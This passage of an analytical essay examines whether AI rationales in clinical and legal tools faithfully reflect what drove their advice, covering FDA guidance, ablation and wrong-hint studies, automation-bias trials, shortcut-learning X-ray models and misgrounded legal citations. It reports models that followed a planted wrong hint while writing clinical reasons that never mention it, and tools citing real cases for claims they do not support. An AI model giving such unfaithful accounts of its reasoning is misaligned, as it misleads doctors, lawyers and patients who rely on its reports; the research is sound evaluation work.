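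In two of the FDA's examples, software discloses a good deal and still fails. In the first, the software suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling gives its purpose, users and patient population. But the doctor can't tell what information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most affected the recommendation. In the second, the software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It identifies its inputs, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or indicate which studies best match the patient. This is a failure of source support because a doctor can't confirm that a study supports a ranking without reading the study.

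### Whether a post hoc rationale could pass

Suppose a language model recommends a treatment, and a separate program then searches the patient's record and the guidelines for anything that supports it. The program reports every fact correctly and quotes the guidelines fairly, but none of this material influenced the recommendation. It is unclear whether the doctor has received the "basis" of the recommendation.

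The purpose of the criterion suggests that she has. Congress wanted professionals to rely on their own judgment, and accurate facts and the relevant guideline are enough for her to do so. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software lists treatment options for kidney failure. Among other things, it describes how the patient's information matches the criteria in practice guidelines, and the search program could produce the same description. The FDA also asks only for a summary of the general approach. The only test of an explanation it mentions is usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand the explanation but not whether it accurately describes the software. On this reading, the criterion requires a good argument for the recommendation but doesn't require a true account of how the software reached it.

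The wording of the guidance weighs against the lenient reading. The basis of a recommendation ordinarily means what it rests on, and the FDA repeatedly uses causal language, such as inputs "used to generate the recommendations" and information "relied upon". The mammogram software fails partly because the doctor cannot learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A rationale that lists variables with no influence leaves her equally uninformed and probably more confident. The kidney example also supports the lenient reading less than it first appears to. That software derives its options from the guidelines, so its description of the match both justifies the options and accurately explains where they came from.

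I think the stricter reading is better. It also protects against the danger in the embolism case, where accurate findings hid a colleague's guess. A developer could avoid misleading the clinician by stating that a model makes the recommendation and a search adds the support afterwards. She would then know to treat the rationale only as an argument, but she still wouldn't know which variables influenced the recommendation.

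In practice, little would stop a developer from following the lenient reading. The FDA does not ask for ablation tests or any other check of causal faithfulness, and developers of exempt software don't have to submit it for review. If the software gave a post hoc rationale that looked like a guideline match, probably no one would notice unless a hospital ran its own tests.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

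Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanation is, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion from an automated system. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system did not prompt her. The FDA holds that urgency makes both errors more likely, since she has less time to consider other information. (The next section covers experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong advice.)

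The effect of time is clearest in two heart disease examples. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The FDA does intend to regulate a program with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, even though the two could use identical inputs and give identical explanations. The FDA draws a similar line between software that recommends care for chronic low back pain and software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, which may need immediate treatment.

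The embolism software would probably fail for this reason alone, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would not exempt it. A clot in the lung can kill within hours, and the FDA already treats software as a device if it looks for possible heart attacks in ECG reports and blood results. For urgent tools, regulators cannot rely on the doctor's review and have to look for evidence that the tool works. Faithful explanations are still useful, but mainly to the people who evaluate a tool before a hospital adopts it or investigate after it has made a mistake.

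The FDA has not defined "time-critical". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the 2022 version left the same uncertainty. The FDA's examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from information such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, and a doctor who receives the prediction may well have an hour to think about it.

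The 2022 version treated urgency as a failure of the third criterion, which concerns support for a professional's decisions. In January 2026 the FDA moved it to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged, but urgency fits better under the fourth criterion, because advice given in an emergency is still advice and the doctor lacks time to check it. The 6 January version still listed urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight, as an article in the National Law Review noted. The FDA deleted that wording on 29 January.

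A change to how the FDA treats single recommendations may matter more. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, finds that the new version permits them more explicitly. Software that issues a specific directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A doctor shown one antibiotic instead of a list of four is not prompted to compare options, so she depends more on the explanation to find a reason for doubt.

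### Three tools compared

How much a clinician can review depends on the type of tool. The FDA gives no figures, so the times below are rough estimates for a doctor who knows the field.

| Tool | What she can check | Time needed | What she cannot check from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline-matching recommendation | The patient's facts, the guideline and the fit between them | Under a minute for a simple rule, 5 to 10 minutes for several treatment options | Whether the software passed over another relevant guideline |
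| Numerical risk alert | The input values, and the validation study if the developer provides it | 1 or 2 minutes for the inputs, half an hour or more for the study | Whether the number is right for this patient |
| Language model's differential diagnosis | Each stated finding, and whether it fits the diagnosis | 5 to 15 minutes, more if she looks up sources | What determined the list and its order |

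In the simplest of the FDA's examples of matching a patient to a guideline, the software warns a doctor not to prescribe a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma. She only needs to confirm that the patient has asthma and that the drug belongs to that class. The kidney failure software takes longer to check, because each treatment may have several criteria and she may want to read the evidence behind them. In both cases she can check the recommendation against a guideline that exists independently of the software. She could therefore judge it almost as well even if the rationale were written after the recommendation was made, although she might miss a guideline that points to a different treatment.

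A risk score is harder to judge on its merits. Suppose the heart disease program gives a patient an 18% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The doctor can quickly confirm his weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood result, and she knows that smoking and high blood pressure raise the risk. But she can't tell from these values whether the figure should be 18% or 9%. To check that, she needs a study that followed patients with similar scores. If about 18 in every 100 had a heart attack or stroke in that time, the score is accurate for the group, though any one patient's risk may differ. Causal faithfulness is seldom a problem when a fixed formula calculates the score from the listed inputs. The doctor's trust depends on the validation study, which she would have to read before the appointment.

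The FDA treats an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device because a doctor called to the bedside can't stop to read a validation study. She can check the patient's temperature and blood pressure, but somebody else must have already examined the evidence that the alarm works.

A doctor can confirm the reasons a language model gives for its diagnoses and still not know whether it left one out or why it ranked them as it did. Suppose a woman has had joint pain and fatigue for months, so her doctor has time to check the model's answer. The model lists lupus (a disease in which the immune system attacks the body), rheumatoid arthritis and an underactive thyroid, with reasons for each. The doctor can confirm that the woman has the rash and antibodies listed under lupus, and that both fit the disease. To find out whether the model has left out a diagnosis, the doctor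 has to draw up her own list. She also can't see whether the model put lupus first because of the antibodies or because a colleague wrote "?lupus" in a letter two years ago.

The FDA's examples include software that offers a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The software may present several diagnoses, or one if the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the result. But the FDA mentions AI only as one of the approaches a developer might describe, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address. A developer using a general language model would struggle with some of the disclosures, because the model's training text is too vast and varied for a doctor to judge whether it represents her patients. In another example, the FDA intends to regulate software that bases a specific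 diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Of the three tools, the language model is the most likely to fail the fourth criterion on the stricter reading, though it is also the most likely to appear to meet it because it can write a fluent rationale for any diagnosis on its list.

### Professional standards and the disclosure rule

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a policy on explainable clinical AI in June 2025. The association calls for explanations that doctors can access, interpret and act on, together with data on safety and efficacy. It also wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether a tool is explainable, not the developer. This would address the main weakness of the FDA's approach if that body tested whether explanations were faithful and not just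 whether doctors found them clear. The association adds that an explanation cannot replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. This matters most for risk scores and urgent alerts, where the doctor can review little.

The World Health Organization published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images. It warns that professionals may overlook a model's errors or leave difficult choices to it. Its recommendations to governments include independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale. Audits help because an auditor can compare many outputs and find patterns that no doctor could see in a model's rationale for one patient.

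Another US standard, which is about to end, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the rules for certifying electronic health record software. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. They include who built and paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performs and how the developer monitors it. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

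In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed abolishing the model card requirement, along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven. But the rule still drops the model card requirement. Pennic (2026) adds in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the information up to date. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

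When ONC proposed removing the cards, it argued that nobody had shown they were clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's reasons for the final decision were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

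The commenters had the better argument, because a hospital committee can read 31 facts about an alert before it reaches a doctor on a night shift, who will not read them herself. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because the FDA does not review exempt software. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates that gap when it concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for many tools. A developer who wants the exemption must still let professionals review the basis of the software's recommendations, though the developer initially decides whether its own product complies. The FDA also recommends, but does not require, disclosing similar facts about data and validation.

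Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. That would preserve the evidence about how well a tool works and for whom. But the attributes describe the tool as a whole, so a hospital would also need the results of ablation and hint tests, from the developer or its own staff, to learn what drove a particular suggestion.

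## What happens when a clinical rationale is not what drove the advice

Two research teams ran such tests in 2026, though neither tested a hospital's own software. Both used MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 of the questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used 150 questions to test six models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training.

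### Deleting the findings that a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to give up to five reasoning steps and to include an exact quotation from the question in each one. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large pockets full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model cited all three findings, so the researchers tested three altered versions of the question.

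Removing a cited finding changed the answer about one time in ten: 10% for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Accuracy fell for all three, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude. Yet Afolabi and colleagues say that removals improved the answers more often than they harmed them, which would be odd if the models had relied on the cited findings. For ChatGPT, 31% of removals on questions it had got wrong produced the right answer, and 5% of removals on questions it had got right produced a wrong one. But it had got only 8 questions wrong and 92 right, so the smaller rate applied to far more questions.

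Bolla and colleagues had each model name five clinical concepts behind its answer, then deleted them from the question one at a time. Deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, ranging from 13% for MiniMax to 33% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Deleting a symptom changed the answer less often (19.2%) than deleting an anatomical finding (31.8%).

When a model answered correctly, about a fifth of the concepts it cited were necessary to its answer (an average score of 0.212), compared with about two fifths when it answered wrongly (0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox. They suggest that a model may reach a right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

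### How far redundant evidence explains the low scores

The silver-haired boy's case shows how easily redundant evidence lowers an ablation score. After the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) raise the same problem in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

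Redundancy could also produce the correctness paradox. Exam writers often supply several clues that point to one answer. If any four of five clues are enough, a model that uses all five will score zero, because deleting any one of them leaves its correct answer unchanged. A harder question may depend on one clue, so deleting it changes the answer. MiniMax's scores fit this pattern, at 0.035 on the 102 questions that most models got right and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. The lower score for correct answers is therefore weak evidence that their rationales are less faithful.

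Unstable answers, by contrast, raise the score. Suppose a model gives one answer in eight runs out of ten and a second answer in the other two. Two runs on the same question will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a single rerun after deleting a concept would make that concept look necessary about a third of the time, even if the deletion had no effect. Bolla and colleagues don't describe rerunning the unchanged question as a control. Models tend to give less consistent answers to questions they get wrong, which would raise the score for wrong answers. Instability would also explain why scores fell as answers became more consistent (a correlation of -0.47), which Bolla and colleagues treat as a sign of stable shortcuts.

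Bolla and colleagues' worked example adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini was given the case of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and three of the model's five concepts passed as necessary. Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are the model's conclusions. Neither appears in the case as they summarise it, so it is unclear what they deleted.

Neither team removed the cited findings together, so the share of the gap that redundancy explains is unknown and could be most of it. A low score on single removals is equally compatible with a rationale that lists factors the system really used and with a model that memorized a public exam question in training and added the clinical reasons afterwards. These studies therefore don't prove that 77% or 90% of cited reasons are false.

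### Wrong hints and unmentioned influence

The hint test gives firmer evidence because the researchers know what they added to the question. Afolabi and colleagues ended it with a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
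| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A doctor reading the ChatGPT or Gemini rationales would have found a few sentences of clinical reasoning for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint behind it. The computer search for admissions looked for set phrases containing the word "hint", so it may have missed admissions that were worded differently. Claude's admissions would have warned a reader but did not make its answers more accurate, since it followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, the search found no admissions from any of the models. That resembles the embolism case when the family doctor's guess is right and the hospital doctor unknowingly counts it twice.

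A line that states the correct answer is an obvious cue, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that a model trained to follow instructions may be expected to obey it. A colleague's query in a letter carries less authority than such a line. Subtler cues had much less effect in Afolabi's study. When the correct answer to every example question was B, the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of new questions, unlike the older models that Turpin's team tested.

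### What doctors and laypeople made of the answers

Patients read these rationales too, usually without a doctor present. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice, and had three models answer each one. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each answer.

The doctors rated ChatGPT's answers highest for medical accuracy (4.03), followed by Claude's (3.65) and Gemini's (3.49), and the gaps in completeness were wider (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98). The laypeople trusted all three about equally (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83). They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand and ChatGPT's the hardest, the reverse of the doctors' order for accuracy. Among Gemini's answers, lay trust rose with the doctors' accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.47), but the two were almost unrelated for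 ChatGPT and Claude (0.03 and 0.12).

The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy, logical consistency and potential harm. Afolabi and colleagues present these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but none of these qualities can show what produced an answer. The comparison is useful as evidence about plausibility, which was a poor guide to accuracy for these lay readers. There were only fifteen raters, and agreement within each group was only moderate.

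### When a faithful explanation does not help

An unfaithful rationale should matter most when the advice is wrong, because a true account might have exposed the mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations expose mistakes. They showed cases of sudden respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

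Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased cut accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. The difference of 2.3 points (figures are rounded) was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

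These heat maps showed the models' bias. One model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its maps marked signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that another model linked heart failure to being overweight, and that its maps marked body fat. Clinicians had evidence that the model was relying on something other than the lungs, and many followed it anyway. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. When a map highlights a collarbone, the clinician still has to work out that the model has estimated the patient's age.

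Other trials also found little extra benefit from simple explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for simulated patients. Seeing a list of the factors behind the AI's suggestion influenced them no more than seeing the suggestion alone. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions, so a hospital can't rely on a satisfaction survey to measure that influence.

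### Doctors reading language-model rationales

Written reasons may work differently from heat maps, because a sentence can name a cause, while a heat map can only highlight a region. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. Accuracy in the chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points higher than among radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than in the group given little or no explanation.

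Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors catch the model's errors. Their results support this when chains of thought are compared with a list of five suggested diagnoses, whose first suggestion radiologists followed in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. The evidence is weaker when they are compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time without one. The chains of thought did more to increase acceptance of correct diagnoses, whether or not the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% with a flawed one. If medical errors in the explanation made so little difference, radiologists would probably not have noticed when a medically correct explanation was unfaithful.

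Citations give doctors something outside the model to check. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

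Most of the harm occurred when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did. These numbers are small, and the support was not assigned at random. A physician who already doubted an answer may have been quicker to reject its sources. Physicians still had reason to trust apparent support, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others, but that trust misled them when the AI was wrong.

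Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and the group whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher. The warning came from outside ChatGPT, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT reporting its reasons faithfully.

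All these trials varied the advice, the format or the apparent evidence. None gave doctors the same wrong advice with a faithful rationale in one group and an unfaithful one in another, so none measured the harm of unfaithfulness. The claim that faithful text would protect patients is therefore still a reasonable guess. A trial using the embolism case would be simple to run. Half the doctors would read the unfaithful rationale, about the swollen calf and the flight, and half would read the faithful one, "the referral letter suggests a clot". The second group would probably discount the suggestion more often than the clinicians in Jabbour's study discounted a highlighted bone, because the reason is stated in plain words and is obviously weak.

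### X-ray models that relied on markers and posture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

DeGrave and colleagues trained models to detect COVID-19 using 408 X-rays of patients with the disease and 112,120 X-rays of other patients. The first set came largely from figures in scientific articles and from websites, and the second came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets, such as the lettering on the films, therefore separated the COVID-19 patients from the others perfectly. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Training on the Spanish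 images and testing on the original ones gave a similar drop, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but many highlighted the letters labeling the left or right side of the body, arrows added to a figure, or the edges of the image. To investigate further, the researchers trained a second kind of model, a generative adversarial network, to alter X-rays from one group so that they convincingly resembled those from the other. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the borders.

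Both methods identify only possible causes, so DeGrave and colleagues tested those causes by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one, the predicted odds of disease rose for the image that received the marker typical of COVID-19 films and fell for the other. The change was greater than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which mimics a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the odds. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

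A heat map for a single patient might not have revealed any of this. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that such a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. A highlighted lung is also ambiguous, because it shows where the model found something but not what it found. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that the COVID-19 images in COVIDx, a widely available collection, differed from the others in sharpness and contrast. A model could exploit such a difference inside the lungs, and its heat map would then highlight the lungs, as a doctor would expect.

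There is no record of these models harming patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because hospitals had laboratory tests for the virus. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. Researchers caught the failure by auditing the models, using image explanations to form hypotheses and experiments to confirm them.

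### Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can justify using a medical AI system that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment may fail even when the explanation for it is convincing. London thinks the important evidence is a careful test of the system on the task doctors will use it for, and that they should not use it for anything else.

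Two articles from 2021 criticize the usual alternative, post hoc explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods can't give a doctor reliable reassurance about a decision for an individual patient. A heat map leaves her to infer why an area of the image affected the output, and she is likely to assume that the model used the same features she would have. Boris Babic and colleagues point out that a post hoc explanation often comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs. The second model may match those outputs for different reasons, and so give only a false sense of understanding. They accept that some uses may need models people can interpret directly, but for other systems they want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness.

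The two articles are closer to London's position than they first appear, since all three put testing ahead of post hoc explanation. DeGrave and colleagues disagree more directly, calling explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, their models could recognise a patient's sex in images from either collection. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a clue and pass both tests.

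Suppose researchers have tested an X-ray tool for pneumonia, a common condition, on 20,000 adults with a cough and a fever, in hospitals like the one considering it. They know the tool's errors, and thousands of pneumonia cases allow them to break the results down by age, sex and type of X-ray machine. A model that mostly detects old age would look respectable on average but fail to distinguish 85-year-olds with pneumonia from those without it. London's position works well here, provided the tests include these comparisons. Heat maps help the auditors decide which comparisons to make, as DeGrave and colleagues found. They add little for the doctor on the ward, and the two 2021 articles are right that a reassuring heat map may discourage her from looking again.

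A woman of 30 might have a heart attack that causes only jaw pain and nausea. If one patient in 10,000 has symptoms like hers, a study of 20,000 will include about two. A tool that gets such cases right only half the time has a one in four chance of getting both right. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than one in ten such cases, researchers would need 29 of these patients without a miss, or about 290,000 patients in all. A tool's high average accuracy is almost no evidence of its accuracy for patients like her, so London's argument, which relies on established accuracy, can't settle her case.

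The doctor might then turn to the rationale, where the warning about false reassurance applies most strongly. Few doctors have seen enough unusual cases to notice a flaw in the argument, and less experienced doctors defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which false suggestions attributed to an AI cut correct readings of mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least. A good suggestion may also come with a bad rationale. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participants had missed. Its reasoning was incoherent and its evidence didn't support the diagnosis, so a doctor who judged the advice by its rationale would have rejected the right answer.

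How much this matters depends on what the doctor does in response to the advice. If the tool suggests a heart attack in the woman with jaw pain, the doctor can order a heart tracing and blood tests, and the results will matter more than any explanation of how the tool reached its suggestion. If it suggests a dental problem and cites the patient's age and lack of chest pain, the doctor may order no tests, because both facts are true and the argument is plausible. She would need to know whether the tool gave any weight to the patient's nausea, and she can't learn that from a post hoc rationale.

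## Why legal research depends on whether the source supports the claim

A lawyer is better placed than that doctor, because she can open the decision that a research tool cites and read it.

### From a claim to an authority that binds the court

Take the shopkeeper who kept paying rent after her lease ran out. The research tool's memo concludes that she has a new lease. Before the junior lawyer can put that to a judge, he needs four things:

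1. A claim about the law that is precise enough to be right or wrong, such as "a landlord who accepts rent after a lease ends grants a new lease".
2. An authority for the claim, meaning a source of law such as a statute or an appeal court's decision.
3. A pinpoint, which is the page or paragraph where the authority supports the claim.
4. A check that the authority still stands and binds the court that will hear the case. A higher court may since have overruled the decision, or it may come from another state, whose rulings the judge is free to ignore.

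Lawyers do much of the fourth step with a citator, a database that flags decisions later courts have reversed, overruled or criticized. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant US legal research services, each have one.

If all four links hold, it hardly matters that the tool produced the answer "yes" before it searched for a decision. A judge bound by the decision must follow it however the lawyer found it, because its authority comes from the court that made it. A binding decision on the same point settles the legal question, whereas a medical finding rarely settles a diagnosis. A swollen calf, for example, is evidence of a clot but doesn't prove there is one, so a doctor has reason to ask how much weight the software gave it.

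A lawyer needs to check every step between the cited source and the claim, because one can fail while the others hold. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis research tool, about the constitutional test for abortion laws. The tool presented the "undue burden" test as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That decision is real, no court had overturned it, and the citator marked it as sound. But the tool had relied on a passage in *Reynolds* that described an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer therefore has to check that the rule still stands, as well as the case cited for it.

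### A real case cited for the opposite of what it decided

A misgrounded citation cites a real source that doesn't support the claim. *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, contains a clear example. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case, and the trial judge applied a sentencing enhancement because he had a leading role. His lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed with briefs first drafted by CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool.

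According to the main brief, the Sixth Circuit had reversed such enhancements on similar facts. The brief cited page 985 of *United States v. Washington* for the words "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

The claim is precise and would help Farris if it were true. The cited case, *Washington*, exists at the volume and page given, and it was decided by the same court that was hearing the appeal. Software that only checked that the case existed would have approved the citation. But the quoted words do not appear in *Washington*, and the judges could find no relevant authority with similar wording. The court had also upheld the enhancement in *Washington*, which is the opposite of what the brief claimed. If the facts were as similar as the brief said, the case helped the prosecution.

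The brief's error about its other case, *United States v. Anthony*, would have been easier to miss. The court canceled an enhancement in *Anthony*, so a lawyer who checked only the result would have thought the brief was right. But the court did so because of a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. The brief also quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, when he had conceded that he did.

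The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", but they found the errors by reading the cited decisions. They did not need to know how CoCounsel had produced the text, and a faithful explanation of how it worked would not have improved the citations. They removed Howe from the case and held that citing real authorities did not excuse him.

The same court had recently dealt with a similar error. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited *United States v. Alvarez* to support the claim that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. But the main opinion in *Alvarez* rejects the idea that false speech is generally unprotected.

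### When the source is real and the summary is true

A citation can also mislead even when the tool describes the source correctly. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If she read the tool's answer on day 40, she might abandon an appeal she could still file.

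Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should ask whether each important claim has a legal warrant. For a claim to have one, its authority must exist, support the claim, apply in the legal context, be current on the relevant date and have the status that the answer gives it. The table applies their account to the 30-day answer.

| What to check | Question | The 30-day rule in this case |
|---|---|---|
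| Jurisdiction | Which legal system governs the question? | US federal law, so a federal rule is the right kind of source |
| Forum | Which court will apply the rule? | A federal court of appeals, which the rule covers |
| Date | Is the rule in force on the relevant date? | Yes |
| Procedural posture | What stage has the case reached? | An appeal from a civil judgment, which the rule covers |
| Source status | Does the source bind the court or only inform it? | It binds the court |
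| Support relation | Does the source support this claim on these facts? | No, because the opponent is a federal agency |

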